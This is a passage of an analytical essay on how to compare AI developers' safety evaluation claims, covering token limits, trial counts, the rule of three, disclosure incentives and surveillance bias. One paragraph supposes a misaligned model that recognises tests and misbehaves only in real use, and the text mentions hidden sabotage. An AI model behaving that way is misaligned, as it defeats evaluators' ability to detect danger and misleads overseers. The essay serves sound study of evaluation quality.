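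Studies of under-elicitation, where a test fails to draw out a model's full ability, give a rougher indication of how much a test misses. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models far more tokens than usual. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens increased scores on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by an average of 11.7 percentage points. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, raising it from 64,000 to 5 million added 11.9 points. On the software benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, where the usual limit is already about 16 million tokens, raising it to 30 million added only 0.3 points. On 71 hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens.

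Newer models generally made better use of the larger limits. A developer that keeps the same limit may therefore be running a less sensitive test with each new model, even though its system card describes the same method.

All this assumes that the model doesn't adapt to the test. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) gives the example of a misaligned model that misbehaves on a random 1% of inputs. If the model being tested is initially as likely to be misaligned in this way as to be safe, about 1,000 clean tests reduce the odds that it is misaligned to less than 1 in 20,000. But a misaligned model that recognises tests and misbehaves only in real use would pass all 1,000, so the clean results wouldn't help distinguish it from a safe one. Testers who measured sensitivity on a planted model that doesn't recognise tests would overestimate their chance of catching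 one that does.

Even a good estimate of s supports only one step in the argument that a model is safe. Developers sometimes set out the whole argument as a safety case, a structured set of claims with evidence for each. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines part of a case that a model couldn't help with cyberattacks. That part has seven components, all of which must hold. If their failures are independent, 95% confidence in the conclusion requires 99.3% confidence in each component, because 0.993^7 is about 0.95. With 95% confidence in each, confidence in the conclusion would be only about 70%. Separate lines of argument for the same claim could raise that confidence, but Barrett and colleagues found it hard to put credible numbers on any of the components.

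### What a run of clean trials rules out

Many tests repeatedly try to get a harmful reply from a model. If n independent attempts produce none, a tester can be 95% confident that the true rate of harmful replies is no higher than about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the same arithmetic applies to industrial safety systems that have run without failure.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons of the rule when many were claiming operations without complications. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators require it for side effects that didn't appear in trials. If A made 300 attempts and B made 3,000, and neither got a harmful reply, both can truthfully write that they observed none, but A has ruled out rates above about 1% and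 B has ruled out rates above about 0.1%.

The number of trials also determines s. If a model gives harmful replies at a rate of r, n independent attempts will reveal at least one with probability 1 − (1 − r)^n, by the same reasoning as for pass@k. The table uses Kaur's figures for the sizes of two benchmarks, the widely used AdvBench (520 prompts) and the largest of the eight sets Kaur reviewed (2,100 prompts). It assumes a 20% chance that the model gives harmful replies at the stated rate and an 80% chance that it never does.

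| Rate of harmful replies | Sensitivity with 520 prompts | Remaining chance | Sensitivity with 2,100 prompts | Remaining chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99.5% | 0.1% | Almost 100% | Almost 0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41% | 13% | 88% | 3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 19% | 19% | 17% |

A set of 520 prompts is an excellent test for a common failure but nearly useless for detecting a rare one, so a reader can't call a benchmark deep or shallow without knowing how rare the harm is.

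The rule of three also requires the trials to be independent, and they often aren't. Benchmark writers tend to produce many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one will probably refuse its near-copies. If B's 3,000 prompts came in groups of 25 with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, they would provide only about as much evidence as 880 independent ones. An expert who tries 100 prompts and adapts each to the last reply has run a single trial, and a second would require starting again with a different expert.

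Developers rarely publish enough to make these corrections. Kaur checked nine public documents on frontier models and found only one result with exact counts of both harmful replies and trials. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts, but the company had sampled five responses to each prompt. Readers can't work out what share of the 1,640 responses was harmful, which matters because users receive individual responses.

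The rule applies only to prompts like those in the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. Those queries came from ordinary users, so the benchmarks may still be close to what attackers would write, but there is no large public collection of real attacks to check this against.

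### When one evaluation is clearly deeper

A reader can sometimes rank two evaluations even when their sensitivity ranges overlap. Suppose B ran A's entire question set in the same way and then added weeks of expert red-teaming. If the two models respond to the tests alike, B's sensitivity must be at least as high as A's, whatever the actual figures, because the extra work could reveal the ability but couldn't undo a detection.

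System cards rarely allow such a direct comparison, so readers have to compare the components of depth one by one. If B did at least as well as A on every component for the same risk, and better on at least one, B's evaluation is deeper. If each developer leads on some components, which evaluation is deeper depends on how much weight the reader gives each component.

Suppose instead that A gave its testers the model's internals but only four days, while B gave its testers six weeks but only black-box access. A reader could score A 3 for access and 1 for time, and B 1 for access and 3 for time. If access counts twice as much as time, A scores higher, 7 to 5. If time counts twice as much, B scores higher by the same amount. The right weights depend on the risk, since internals may matter more for detecting hidden sabotage and time may matter more for a long hacking task. A single assurance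 level has these weights built in, so a reader who wants to choose them needs a profile with separate scores.

More resources don't guarantee a more sensitive test either. Charnock and colleagues expect wider access to reduce both missed dangers and false alarms, which is reasonable for skilled evaluators. But in the AuditBench study, one tool meant to make models more honest cut the investigator's success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%. A reader can be more confident that B's evaluation was deeper if B ran more tests than if it only had more tools.

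### The penalty for looking harder

Null results favour the developer that tested more deeply, if readers know how deeply it tested, but reported problems often make that developer look worse. Suppose developers A and B each have a model with 20 flaws. A's tests find 10 and B's deeper tests find 18. If both report everything they found, B's model looks almost twice as bad. But if both also fix everything they found, A's model still has 10 flaws and B's has only 2.

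Comparisons of hospitals' blood clot rates have the same problem. *Evaluation of surveillance bias and the validity of the venous thromboembolism quality measure* (Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues, 2013) found that hospitals with higher quality scores gave preventive treatment more often but had worse clot rates, even after adjusting for patients' risk. MDedge's *VTE rate does not accurately measure quality care* reports that the hospitals that did the fewest scans diagnosed 5.0 clots per 1,000 discharges, while those that did the most diagnosed 13.5. A patient who chose the hospital with the fewest reported clots might therefore have chosen the one that did the fewest scans.

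*Timing of pharmacological thromboprophylaxis in severe traumatic brain injury*, a review of patients with severe brain injuries, found a similar pattern. Doctors found clots in 5.5% of patients when they tested only those with a clinical reason for it, 15.1% with one planned scan and 20.7% with scans twice a week. The last two figures each come from a single group of patients, so differences between the groups may explain part of the gap. The review also notes that routine scanning finds more clots in the veins without reducing the number that reach the lungs. Some of the problems found by a deeper search may therefore be minor, so a fair comparison of AI developers would consider how serious the problems are as well as how many each developer reports.

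If buyers and raters penalise developers for the problems they find in their own models, as the Future of Life Institute's criteria for an A can do, a developer can improve its reputation by testing less. Raters could weaken this incentive by grading how thoroughly a developer tested separately from what it found, and by giving credit for problems it fixed before release.

### What silence shows

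A developer can also avoid the penalty by publishing nothing, though in 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that silence shouldn't protect a firm. Suppose five developers have tests with sensitivities of 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10%, and each can prove its figure at no cost. If they all stay silent, readers assume the average of 50%, so the developer at 90% gains by publishing. The average for the other four is then 40%, so the developers at 70% and 50% publish too. The last two average 20%, so the developer at 30% also publishes, and readers know that the one still silent has the least sensitive test.

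The argument weakens if publishing takes staff time or reveals secrets. Suppose a developer therefore publishes only if doing so would raise readers' estimate by more than 15 percentage points. The top three still publish. The developer at 30% would gain only 10 points, so it stays silent along with the developer at 10%, and readers can't tell the two apart.

Comparing two safety claims fails if readers can't check them, because a developer at 10% can simply claim 90%. AI safety claims are fairly close to this case. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, or whether a developer softened or withheld a negative finding.

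Omissions in evaluation reports are too common to identify the worst developers. Of the 20 reports that Staufer and colleagues scored, 13 gave no information about the testers' access and resources, and 17 gave none about how the testers were chosen and paid. Those 17 included reports by the UK AI Security Institute and METR, which few people would count among the least careful evaluators.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* (Loke, Price and Herxheimer, 2007) advises that if a medical study doesn't mention side effects, it is usually safest to assume that the researchers didn't look for them or didn't record them. Applying this sensible rule to an AI model means setting s to zero when the developer doesn't report on a danger, which leaves the chance of that danger at p. If A had published nothing about biological weapons, the reader's estimate would still be 20%.

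Silence about one risk in an otherwise detailed report deserves more suspicion. If B publishes full results on hacking and AI research but nothing on biology, cost is a weak explanation, since B has shown that it can test and report. Security concerns might explain the gap better, but B could still state that it ran the tests and that an outside body has seen the results.

### Questions to ask of any two claims

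- Do both claims concern the same danger, the same kind of attacker and the version that users will get? If not, a difference in depth may not be the main difference between them.
- How likely was each model to have the ability before testing? Results from equally capable models are useful evidence here, including a rival's bad news.
- Did the testers try their method on models known to have the ability? If so, how many models did they use, how many did they catch, and how often did they flag harmless ones?
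- How many independent trials did each developer run, and what did it count as a trial?
- Did one developer do everything the other did and more? If not, which components of depth matter most for this danger?
- Did the developer that reports more problems have a worse model, or did it search harder? What did it fix?
- Who could have stopped the testers from publishing a bad result?
- What does each report leave out that the other includes?
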